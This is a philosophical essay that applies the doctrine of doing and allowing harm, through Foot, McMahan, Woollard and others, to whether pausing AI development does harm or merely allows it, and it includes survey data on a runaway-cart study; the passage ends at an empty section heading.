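# Removed Protections and the Normal Course of Events: Does Slowing AI Do Harm or Allow It?

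## Doing harm, allowing harm and the dispute over slowing AI

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. They call this claim the doctrine of doing and allowing, and since the late 1960s they have debated it in connection with euthanasia, abortion, war and famine. It also bears on a newer question. Suppose a company or government slows AI development and people are harmed, either because a rival releases an unsafe system or because a treatment that AI would have helped find arrives years late. Did the company or government do that harm, or allow it?

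Proposals to slow AI date back to at least March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The idea was still under discussion in 2026. Companies and governments may therefore have to answer for the effects of holding back as well as the effects of what they build.

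### The boulder and the snakebite

In *If This Is My Body*, Fiona Woollard (2013) introduces the doctrine with two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In Push, a boulder blocks the only road. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor, who is trapped below. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he lets it roll and it kills Victor.

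Victor's loss is the same in both cases, and so is the sacrifice Bob would have to make to spare him. Yet most people think that Bob may drive on but may not push. Some will reply that a person may do anything to save his own life. In *The New Trolley Problem*, an essay on driverless cars, Woollard suggests that they imagine Bob facing a smaller loss. At some point, they should find that he may let Victor die to avoid that loss but may not kill him to avoid it.

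The doctrine concerns how much justification an agent needs, not how bad the conduct is. Warren Quinn, who defended the doctrine in 1989, compared it to privacy. The police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but if they break in without good reason, that is, if anything, worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that, by the same reasoning, letting someone die without justification can be as bad as killing someone without justification.

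Deciding whether a slowdown does harm or only allows it would not settle whether the slowdown is right. Allowing harm can be wrong, because people sometimes have to help: in one of Woollard's examples, a car owner must drive a heart-attack victim to hospital even though the trip will badly damage the car. Doing harm can be permissible, because strong enough reasons can override the constraint against it. But the classification affects which reasons are enough. The natural argument for slowing AI is that some people may lose by it, but more will be safe. Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* compares two cases in which a jeep driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide. The driver may pass by a single person who needs rescuing from some other disaster, but may not run over someone trapped on a narrow road to reach the five. Similarly, the larger number may be reason enough to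 slow AI if doing so only allows harm, but ordinarily not if it does harm.

Neither good intentions nor uncertainty about the outcome settles whether someone has done harm or allowed it. A motorist who kills a pedestrian without noticing has done harm, while someone who deliberately leaves a child to drown for an inheritance has allowed it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman slips small doses of poison into her victim's meals, with a one-in-five chance that they will not work. If the victim dies of them, she has killed. A developer that pauses may likewise have done harm, even though it wishes nobody ill and cannot know who will suffer as a result.

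### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Foot looked for the line between doing and allowing in the harmful sequence, the chain of events that leads to a particular harm. Coroners identify such a sequence when they state what someone died of. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, began with two ways of allowing. People forbear to prevent a harm when they could stop a sequence already under way but do not, as when someone lets a leaking tap run. People enable a harm when they remove an obstacle holding the sequence back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water flow.

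On her later account, an agent does harm by initiating a sequence, for instance by putting poison in a drink, or by sustaining one that would otherwise have ended. Woollard's survey article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the addition of sustaining to a footnote.

None of these works discusses pauses in AI development, so applying them to a pause requires a further inference. A developer whose system shuts down the equipment in a hospital initiates a harmful sequence, and if it keeps the system running after learning of the fault, it sustains one. A developer that pauses seems to do neither. If a patient dies of a cancer for which AI would have helped find a drug, the cancer killed her, and the developer at most forbore to prevent it. If a rival's system causes a disaster, the rival initiated the sequence. On Foot's four relations, then, the harms of a slowdown look like harms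 allowed. But a pause may also remove something that was holding the rival's system back, and philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm.

Timing raises another difficulty, because the rival's system may not exist when the pause begins, so there may seem to be no sequence yet for anyone to allow. Quinn put a similar problem to Foot. A helpful man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man let him die, but it sounds odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Woollard answers that the order of events does not matter. A driver who passes a trapped man without helping leaves him to die whether the boulder is rolling then or starts to roll several hours later. It matters instead whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of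 the agent's behaviour. She concedes that Foot never explains this independence, and that it cannot be causal, since people who allow a harm could usually have prevented it.

Her own proposal is to ask whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence or only a background condition for it. The boulder's rolling downhill is part of the sequence that killed Victor, while the absence of a wall in its way is normally a background condition. An agent does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a condition. Sorting the facts requires further rules, one of which depends on what people take for granted as normal.

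On this approach, someone can do harm even if the harm would have happened anyway. In a case from Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin named Sassan shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Sassan kills the victim, even though the victim would have died without him. Similarly, if a developer's system injures people, the fact that a competitor would have released something similar a month later does not mean the developer merely allowed the harm.

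### Acts and omissions

A company can slow down by cancelling a training run that is under way, or by never scheduling the next one. The first is an act and the second an omission, but it would be strange if that alone made them morally different. Foot argued that a respirator that someone had to turn on every morning would raise the same moral problems as the ones hospitals have, which run until someone turns them off.

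People can allow harm by acting. Woollard borrows an example from Jeff McMahan in which a man will become disfigured unless he has an expensive operation within the week. He seizes a wealthy stranger's wallet, which holds enough cash to pay for the operation, but the stranger chases him and takes it back. The stranger has acted, yet he has merely allowed the disfigurement. People can also do harm by failing to act, as in Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up. Not everyone accepts these classifications. Quinn built his account on the difference between action and inaction, and on a view of that kind it could matter a good deal whether the company cancelled the run or never planned it.

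### Why the difference might matter

Quinn tied the doctrine to the idea that a person's body is his own. If others may injure him whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over his body, which then "seems rather to belong to the human community". Howard-Snyder found this defence odd, objecting that it shows people need some special protection but would equally support ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

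Woollard tries to fill the gap with imposition, an intrusion by one person into what belongs to another. She takes the idea from Frances Kamm, who compared two drivers. One swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and the other does so to save a pedestrian from some other danger. Both make the same effort, but the first avoids intruding on the pedestrian, while the second accepts an intrusion for the pedestrian's sake.

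Woollard distinguishes causal from normative imposition. In causal imposition, one person's behaviour reaches another's body or belongings through an unbroken chain of "substantial facts", her term for facts fit to be part of a sequence. Bob causally imposes on Victor when he pushes the boulder. In normative imposition, one person's needs require another to make his body or belongings available for that person's use. A duty to park in front of the boulder would be a normative imposition on Bob.

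Woollard argues that for something to belong to a person, she needs protection both from others using it and from having to use it for them. A laptop is not really hers if others may use it whenever they want, or if she must type out strangers' work whenever this would help them more than it would burden her. This protection must also have limits. If a sudden rainstorm soaks her while a bystander holds a spare umbrella, the bystander has not infringed her authority over her body, and a right to the umbrella would extend that authority to the bystander's belongings. A constraint against doing harm, combined with a permission to allow it, gives people both protections, which a ranking of upper and lower halves would not. Woollard concludes that some version of the doctrine holds if anything at all belongs to us, even just our own bodies.

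One objection is that Woollard uses one word for two separate arguments, since nothing happens to a person who is merely subject to a demand. She grants the difference but maintains that both are intrusions. The difference matters somewhat for AI, because the two protections may not be equally strong. Woollard holds that people's authority over their bodies is much more important than their authority over other things. A company that stops training models withholds computers and money, so its permission to allow harm should be weaker than Bob's when his life is at stake. The people whom an AI system might kill still have the strongest protection.

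### Philosophers who reject the doctrine

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) gave the best-known argument against the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes in planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones behaves no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He later extended the claim to famine in *Killing and Starving to Death*. Foot replied that Jones violates duties of charity and care, while Smith violates a duty not to interfere. Both violations may be equally bad here, but in other circumstances a good reason could override one duty and not the other.

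Shelly Kagan also faults Rachels's method, although he too opposes the doctrine. According to Woollard's companion survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, he points out that a factor may matter in one pair of cases and not in another, and that pairs like the boulder cases give the opposite result. He objects to the doctrine because he thinks no account of the distinction both fits our intuitions and identifies something morally important. On one such account, an agent does harm if the victim would have fared better had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to a younger brother who has squandered his inheritance. Without the king, the brother would have had the throne, so by this test the king killed him, though plainly he only let him starve.

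In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wanted to distinguish, in non-moral terms, what happens because someone did something from what happens because he did not. He came to draw the distinction by asking whether most of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to the harm, and he thought it obvious that this could make no moral difference. Woollard disagrees, arguing that having to make one specific movement for another person's sake restricts freedom far more than having to avoid one.

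For Rachels, Kagan and Bennett, whether a slowdown does harm or allows it makes no moral difference in itself. They can still consider how much harm it brings and prevents, the motives behind it and how burdensome the alternative would have been. A difficulty for their position is that, other things being equal, it gives a laboratory as strong a reason to hurry a life-saving drug as to hold back a system that would kill the same number of people.

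### Who stops and who carries on

Restraint here means any deliberate pause, slowdown or limit on developing more capable AI. It may bind a single developer, the developers in one country or the whole industry, and the doctrine applies differently to each.

A developer that stops alone withholds its own staff and computers while its rivals carry on. It may stop whatever they do, or stop on the understanding that it will resume if they do not follow. The hard version of the case assumes that the developer takes more precautions than its rivals, though whether any real company fits is a separate question. A disaster would then come about through a rival's decisions. Woollard observes that we do not typically say an agent has done or allowed harm when the sequence ran wholly through someone else's independent will, and she leaves open whether this matters morally. Elizabeth I still counts as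 having killed Mary, Queen of Scots, because the executioner acted on her order, whereas a competitor that presses ahead acts for its own reasons.

A government that halts developers on its territory but not those abroad is in a different position, because it mostly forbids other people to use what is theirs rather than withholding something of its own. On Woollard's reasoning, the permission to allow harm protects people's use of their own belongings, so a government cannot claim that permission merely because the companies it restrains have it.

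If the whole industry stops, the government's difficulty remains, but a less careful rival can no longer cause the disaster. The harm still to account for is that the benefit comes late and people die waiting for it.

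## Moving a safety net: when removing a protection counts as doing harm

Foot counted removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm. If that is true of every barrier, a careful developer that had been holding back a reckless rival could stop work and would at most be allowing any harm that followed. But some people who remove a protection seem to kill rather than let die, and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about which removals count as killing.

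### The enemy and the firefighter

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan describes a person who leaps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter quickly places a self-standing net below and leaves to do other work. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies. In a second version, the firefighter moves the net himself because two people need it at another building.

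McMahan held that an enemy who takes a safety net from under a jumper kills him, whereas a firefighter who takes it away lets him die. Similarly, he held that an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

The enemy wants a death and the firefighter wants to save lives, so people may call the enemy's act a killing simply because it is vile, or judge the firefighter leniently because they admire him. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard therefore gives the agent the same motive in two cases. The agent needs the net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. Woollard thinks that if the net is the agent's own, he merely allows the jumper's death and acts permissibly, but if it is the jumper's, he does harm and acts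 wrongly. Malice cannot explain the difference, because he acts for Violet's sake in both cases.

Woollard also stipulates that everyone involved is a private citizen. This matters because a fire service may have a legal duty to help people in burning buildings, and a jumper with a legal claim to that help does not depend only on a stranger's kindness.

The person who removes a protection may be far from the victims. In McMahan's Impoverished Village, a man has given his accountant full power of attorney. He learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income, which would save the lives of people in a poor, remote village. He phones to stop the payment, and the villagers die. His act took away what would have saved them, but hardly anyone would say that he killed them. He declined to give, just as he might have declined if the accountant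 had asked him first.

### McMahan's test

McMahan's rule is that removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. A barrier is self-sustaining if it goes on protecting without further effort from its provider, and operative once it has begun to protect. The idea is that withdrawing unfinished aid only breaks off a rescue, whereas a victim who needs nothing more from the provider is already safe until the provider interferes.

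The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net. The firefighter merely allows harm when he moves the net he provided, because although it stands up by itself, nobody has landed in it yet, so it is not yet operative. The man with the accountant also allows harm, because he was providing the money and it had not reached the village. In another case, Hospital, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator unplugs him to save five new arrivals. The respirator is already operative, but it protects the patient only while the hospital keeps supplying it, so the doctor also allows harm.

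Applied strictly, the rule would count a second firefighter as a killer if he moved the net that the first had placed. McMahan avoids this by accepting that one person can act on behalf of another, or that several can act as a team, in which case the same team provided and withdrew the net. A passer-by who moves the net for the same good reason is a harder case, because he might be joining the rescue or interfering with it.

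Under the test, whether someone does harm or allows it also depends heavily on how the protection works. Suppose a farmer builds a flood bank on his own land, and for ten years it protects the houses below without any upkeep. Then he levels it to plant more trees, and the houses flood. He provided the bank, but it was self-sustaining and operative, so he has done harm. If he had protected the houses equally well with a pump that needed daily attention, and then stopped attending to it, he would merely have allowed the flood.

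The Gallows case raises a doubt about what "self-sustaining" means. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone opens the trapdoor by pulling a lever. This is plainly a killing, although it only removes a floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan's test may give the wrong answer if the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever. The floor then supports the man only while its owner keeps lending it, so it may not count as self-sustaining. But then the farmer's flood bank may not count either, since it stands on his land. To apply the test, one must know whether letting others keep using one's property counts as a further contribution, or whether only further effort does.

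McMahan himself doubted that such distinctions could matter much. Suppose someone must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. At the end of the article, McMahan asks whether how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than the entire extra life that would be lost.

### Woollard's test

McMahan asks who provided the barrier and whether it was already working by itself, while Woollard asks who was entitled to it. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015), a review of the book in which she developed her account, explains her test with a case called Rock. Y is in a car rolling down a slope towards a cliff. A large rock in its path would stop it, but X moves the rock, and Y goes over the cliff and dies.

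Suppose first that Y has no claim to the rock. That X moved the rock is a positive fact about his behaviour, so it is substantial, meaning that it can be part of a harmful sequence. But X never touched the car, and moving the rock mattered only because it left no rock in the car's path, which is a negative fact. A negative fact can be substantial if it runs against what people take for granted, but nobody takes it for granted that there will be a rock on a slope. The absence of the rock is therefore only a condition. This leaves a gap in the chain between X and the death, so although X acted, he merely allowed Y to die.

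Now suppose that the rock belongs to Y, who put it there in case his car ever rolled. The absence of a rock in the car's path is still a negative fact, but the missing rock is Y's and was protecting him. Woollard calls such an absence "relatively substantial", meaning that it counts as part of this particular sequence although absences normally do not. The sequence therefore no longer has a gap, and X has done harm.

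For an absence to be relatively substantial, it must be the absence of a barrier to harm, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The barrier belongs to the victim, or to a third party who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim.
- The victim has a non-need-based claim to the barrier.

A non-need-based claim rests on something like ownership, a promise, a contract or a law. Need alone cannot give someone a claim, because anyone in the path of a boulder needs whatever is going to stop it. If need were enough, everyone who removed a barrier would do harm, including the man who phoned his accountant.

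Under the condition about third parties, the enemy does harm even if the jumper does not own the net, because its owner put it there to protect him. When the firefighter moves the net, the owner, or someone acting for the owner, withdraws permission for the jumper to use it.

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains why she gives ownership so much importance. In another version of the snakebite case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor and a parked car will stop it, but Bob drives the car away to reach a hospital. She thinks he may do this if the car is his own, but not if it is Victor's. She argues that other people leave our property alone by default while we are using it, so the removal of Victor's car is substantial enough to be part of what happened to him. This fits her defence of the doctrine as a protection against imposition, since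 it would intrude on a person's property either to take Victor's car or to require Bob to leave his own car there.

Woollard may seem to have built the moral conclusion into her definition. If taking the car counts as doing harm only because it violates a right, it is unsurprising that doing harm is harder to justify. She replies that her claim is not purely moral, and that Bob must make a greater sacrifice to avoid taking Victor's car because taking it would be harming Victor. The reply is fair as far as it goes, since someone can agree that the car is Victor's without agreeing that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But on her account, people who disagree about who has a claim to a protection will also disagree about whether removing it did harm.

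Removing one's own barrier still differs from standing by. Suppose the agent takes back his net only because heat from the fire might damage its expensive frame. Woollard observes that many people would call this murder, though they would not say the same of an owner who never put his net out. She concludes that action and inaction differ morally even when both count as allowing harm. A person who withdraws a protection may therefore need a better reason than someone who never offered it.

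### Barriers that belong to nobody

Many barriers, such as most rocks on hillsides, have no owner. By the conditions that Blair reports, removing one merely allows harm, unless the victim has some other claim to it or people take its presence for granted. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland imagine a man who saves his own arm or leg from a runaway cart by moving a rock. With the rock gone, a second cart gets past and kills an innocent person. Barry and Øverland think moving the rock is plainly impermissible. Woollard remarks in her 2019 article that she does not, which fits this reading of Blair's conditions.

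Other statements of her view are less clear. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives an earlier formula, which she offers only as a rough one. Under it, an agent merely allows harm when he is linked to the harm through a negative fact about his own behaviour or resources. An ownerless rock is not one of his resources, so moving it might count as doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the book also refers to facts about the agent's "body or belongings", but does not cover things that nobody owns. Blair's version is the most exact of the three, and under it, someone who moves an ownerless rock allows harm.

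McMahan's test gives the opposite result. X did not provide the rock, so he does harm by moving it, whether or not anyone owns it.

An example in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm*, another review of Woollard's book, supports McMahan on this point. Only Peter knows that a cave on Mars contains a pocket of breathable air. He finds his sworn enemy Paul trapped inside with no oxygen left in his suit, and uses a machine to suck out the air. The air does not seem to belong to either man, and nobody takes it for granted that there is air on Mars, yet Peter clearly seems to kill Paul. Some of this impression may come from Peter's hatred. If Peter were suffocating too, and pumped the same air into his own tank, it would be less obvious that he had killed Paul. Anyone who still thought so would need to explain why without appealing to ownership.

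### A landslide, a stabbing and a gun

Blair also objects that the test counts some obvious killings as allowings. In his Landslide case, Y's car is at the top of a steep slope, and a large rock at the bottom lies between the car and a cliff. X pushes the car, which sets off a landslide as it rolls. The landslide washes the rock away, and Y goes over the cliff and dies. X has surely killed Y, but the death depends on the absence of a rock that Y did not own, which seems to leave the same gap as in Rock.

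One possible answer is that in Rock, X affects Y only through the missing rock, while Landslide also involves a rolling car and a sliding hillside. Blair replies that Impoverished Village contains extra positive facts too. After the phone call, the accountant may notify the bank, and someone there may type something into a computer. If facts like these were enough, the caller would have killed the villagers.

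Woollard suggested a better answer to him. Suppose the barrier had disappeared for a reason unrelated to the agent. If someone else had moved the rock at the last minute in Landslide, Y's death would still have depended on X's push. In Rock, X would have had no part in the death. Likewise, if the money for the village had gone missing for some other reason, the phone call would have made no difference. So in Rock and Impoverished Village, unlike in Landslide, the agent is connected with the death only through the barrier's absence.

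This deals with Landslide, but Blair thinks it creates trouble elsewhere. Suppose Smith stabs Jones in the heart. Blair, drawing on Jonathan Schaffer's work, points out that Jones dies from an absence of blood to his brain. If the blood had stopped flowing for another reason, the death would not have depended on the stabbing. So Smith seems merely to have let Jones die. Woollard could say that people take it for granted that blood flows, but Blair doubts that this would help in a place where stabbings were common. Ownership seems to offer Woollard a more direct answer. The blood was Jones's own and its flow was keeping him alive, so its absence arguably meets her first condition.

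Guns are harder to explain in this way. Schaffer argues that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, such as a catch that holds back a spring. That catch normally belongs to the gunman. If ownership were all that mattered, shooting someone would be like Bob driving off in his own car. A defender of Woollard's test has to find another reason to count releasing the spring as part of the harmful sequence.

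Someone may also make his own barrier dangerous instead of removing it. Elselijn Kingma and Woollard extend the account to pregnancy, treating the pregnant woman's body as a barrier that protects the fetus. They argue that contaminating a barrier is morally different from standard cases of doing harm, because it affects the victim only through the victim's use of the barrier. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, accept that harming someone who depends on one's support may be less serious than harming someone who does not, but argue that it can still be wrong. Hershenov then imagines a modern Medici who builds up a tolerance to arsenic and poisons her anaemic enemy through a blood transfusion. Even if she was free to withhold this aid from her own body, it is hard to believe that she merely allows his death.

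### One answer for every barrier

Quinn and Bennett avoid questions of ownership by treating everyone who removes a barrier as doing harm. Quinn does so because the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. Bennett's test, which considers the ways the agent could have moved, gives the same answer. Guns are the best evidence for their view. If ordinary shootings work by removing a barrier, it seems arbitrary to excuse people who remove nets.

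The main difficulty for this view is Impoverished Village, where it implies that the man who phones his accountant kills the villagers. It also implies that someone does harm by cancelling a direct debit to a charity, or by ducking a missile that then hits another person. Quinn saw that some cases might call for "special amendments" to his account, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes that he never explained them.

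Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view, that everyone who removes a barrier merely allows harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his defence. The view makes good sense of Hospital and Impoverished Village, where the agent did not create the danger. Rickless thinks that the malice of the enemy with the net distorts our judgement of that case. If a passer-by moved the net from under one person to save five, Rickless would say that the passer-by merely allowed the one to die. He treats Gallows separately, because pulling the lever starts a threatening sequence where there was none, and so counts as doing harm.

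Woollard's case about Violet is a problem for this defence, because the agent has the same motive whether he takes his own net or the jumper's, yet the two acts still seem different. Rickless's treatment of Gallows also seems inconsistent with what he says elsewhere. Quinn's furnace case seemed to show that someone could let an elderly neighbour die without any earlier threat. Rickless replied that the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold were a threat all along. But if cold weather threatens a man whose furnace is still burning, then gravity and a noose would seem to threaten a man standing on a closed trapdoor.

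Removing a barrier also seems morally more serious than failing to provide one. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Some of his cases involve people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay in place. A family that builds a house below a dam, for instance, relies on the dam, which it could not have done if the dam had never been built.

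### A third category

Some philosophers conclude that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He considers it morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the agent does not own the resources the victim needs. His verdicts are close to McMahan's.

Timothy Hall speaks of denying resources, which he thinks differs from both doing and allowing harm in moral weight as well as in kind. He argues that nobody has shown what denying someone a resource has in common with failing to act. He points out that its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of standard cases of doing and allowing harm. He also holds that the constraint against doing harm in standard cases comes from personal rights that people have before any political arrangements exist,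 while the rules about denying resources do not come from such rights.

Barry and Øverland use the word "enabling", as Foot did, but make it a separate category. On their account, an agent does harm only when there is a relevant action by the agent and a complete causal process from that action to the harm. When an agent allows harm, both are missing. An agent enables harm when there is a relevant action but no complete process, as when someone removes a rock from the path of a cart that is already rolling. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

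Barry and Øverland treat a moved rock differently if it was holding a cart at the top of a hill. When someone removes it, stored energy carries the cart down to the victim. They count this as a complete causal process, so the agent does harm. The same reasoning might explain Gallows, where opening the trapdoor releases the energy of the man's own fall.

Woollard objects that physical energy is too narrow a basis for the distinction. A donation through internet banking or the passing of a law can also be part of an unbroken sequence, though energy and momentum do little to explain how. She also objects that, on this account, Bob would enable harm whichever of the two cars he took, yet taking Victor's seems much harder to justify. She agrees that removing one's own barrier is morally different from standing by, so part of the disagreement may be only about how to use the word "allow". But Barry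 and Øverland would still need to explain why it matters so much whose car it was.

### Asking people about a runaway cart

The argument for a third category rests partly on three experiments reported in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014). The participants were 720 Americans recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had 240 participants, and nobody could take part in more than one. Each person read one short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man named Tom. Each experiment used eight stories, and thirty people read each one.

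The stories differed in what another man, John, did. In Push, he pushes the cart. In Stayback, he fails to put a rock in its way. In Remove, he takes away a rock that would have stopped it, and in Interpose, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping. Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be injured and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he does not know and could not be expected to.

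The first group had to say whether John did harm or allowed it. The second group could also answer that he enabled it. The third group rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | First group: "allowing" | Second group: "enabling" | Third group: average agreement that John should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
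| Stayback, culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

In the first experiment, Remove and Interpose fell between Push and Stayback, as the researchers had predicted. When people could also answer "enabling", most of those who read the innocent version of Remove chose it. Among those who read the culpable version, 37% chose enabling, 33% doing and 30% allowing, so enabling led by one vote. Across both versions, people were clearly more likely to choose enabling for Remove than for Stayback. The difference between Remove and Push narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

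People's answers about compensation depended heavily on whether John was to blame. When he knew what would happen, they held him about as responsible for removing the rock as for pushing the cart. When he did not know, they held him no more responsible than if he had failed to put a rock in the way. Barry and colleagues conclude that people distinguish enabling from both doing and allowing, at least when deciding who should pay.

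Some results do not fit that conclusion well. Push is supposed to be the model case of doing harm, but more than half of those who read the innocent version said that John enabled the harm. They may have wanted a milder word for an accident. In the first experiment, 83% said that John did harm in the culpable version of Push, against 57% in the innocent one, although Barry and Øverland maintain that judgements about clear cases do not change with the agent's knowledge or intentions.

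The stories have a more important limitation for the dispute between McMahan and Woollard. They never mention who owned the rock or who put it there, so they cannot show whether people would distinguish Bob's car from Victor's.

Surveys like these are useful because most philosophers in this debate claim to describe common-sense morality. If they say a case is obviously one of doing harm and half the public disagrees, they need to explain the disagreement. But a majority could be wrong about a case, and its answers do not establish that the categories it uses matter morally. The influence of blame is a particular problem. A 2008 study by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also found that moral judgements affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already disapproves of an agent for removing a protection may be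 readier to say that the agent did harm, and that description cannot then independently support the disapproval.

The table below applies the main accounts to the cases. Some entries are inferences from an account rather than verdicts its author gave, including all the Gallows entries except Rickless's.

| Account | Enemy takes the net | Firefighter moves the net | Impoverished Village | Rock that nobody owns | Victim's own rock | Gallows |
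|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and Bennett | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Rickless | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing (new sequence) |
| McMahan | Doing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Doing, but perhaps allowing if the agent owns the trapdoor |
| Woollard | Doing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Doing if the man has a claim to the floor, or if people take it for granted that it will hold |
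| Hanser | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing | Preventing rescue, equivalent to allowing | Preventing rescue, equivalent to allowing | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing | Unclear |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Probably doing (release of energy) |

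## The absent actor and the missing oxygen: what counts as the normal course of events

Ownership explains why someone who takes a jumper's own net does harm. But some absences seem to be part of a harm even when nobody owned the missing thing. In one of Woollard's cases, Bob pumps the oxygen out of her bedroom while she sleeps, and she dies. Bob has plainly killed her, yet he is connected with her death only through an absence. The same is true of a man who moves an ownerless rock from the path of a runaway car, but on her account he merely allows the driver to die. People can even do harm by being absent themselves. Foot pointed out that when an actor stays away on the night, he has usually ruined the show himself and not just allowed it to go badly.

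Woollard explains the classification by what people take for granted. They assume that bedrooms contain oxygen and that actors turn up, but nobody assumes that there will be a rock on a slope. The classification therefore depends partly on a normal course of events. This could matter for a company that stops developing AI, since stopping also creates an absence. But philosophers disagree about how to identify the normal course, and about whether what people regard as normal should affect who has done harm.

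### What goes without saying

Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, described the actor as starting a very short sequence by failing to go on stage, which ends in a spoiled performance. This fits the case into Foot's account, but it does not explain why his absence starts a sequence when the absence of everyone else in the city does not.

People ordinarily distinguish real causes from mere conditions, but Woollard saw two obstacles to relying on a theory of causation here. First, on two of the three main approaches to causation, a "real cause" is whichever condition seems interesting or significant to the person asking. Second, some consequences of what people do are not effects. A man who has promised not to sit down breaks his promise by sitting, but his sitting does not cause the promise to break. She concluded that Foot's account was incomplete until someone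 could explain why some absences belong to a sequence and others do not.

Woollard's later answer relies on substantial facts. Blair quotes her as defining a substantial fact as one that tells us "of some change or addition to the world". An absence normally does not, but it counts as substantial if it contradicts normal presuppositions. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Woollard says that these presuppositions are things we assume to be true unless someone tells us otherwise. When one of them fails, we see a disruption to the way "we can reasonably expect the world to be". In the bedroom case, Bob pumped out the oxygen, there was no oxygen in the room, and the victim died. The missing oxygen is a negative fact, but it is surprising enough to count as part of the sequence, so the sequence has no gap. In the actor's case, the surprising negative fact is about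 his own behaviour. He stayed away, the theatre cancelled the performance, and the audience went home disappointed.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that these cases belong together. The audience suffers because people acted on a false expectation. But Woollard also applies her rule to Graeme, a man who ruins his teeth by not brushing them, and his teeth would decay whatever anyone expected. The actor may do harm because people relied on him, but then something else would have to explain Graeme's case.

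The reviewer's other example is more troubling for Woollard. In it, everyone in a certain place is expected to go to church on Sundays, and almost everyone does. One resident never goes and does not want to. If his absence somehow leads to harm, he may count as having done the harm, because his absence goes against what people presuppose. A constraint against doing harm would then require him to go to church. Yet Woollard defends the doctrine partly because it protects people from having to put their bodies at the service of others.

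Woollard could reply that a constraint against doing harm does not in itself impose on anyone, but may do so when a case has some extra feature. She allows for such cases in a footnote. Here the extra feature would be the neighbours' expectations, and it is hard to see why these should reduce his authority over his own body. The reviewer thinks this problem affects only certain kinds of fact and leaves Woollard's main argument intact. That seems right, but an actor's absence and a churchgoer's absence are facts of the same kind, so the problem affects the cases the rule was meant to explain.

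### Leaving nature to take its course

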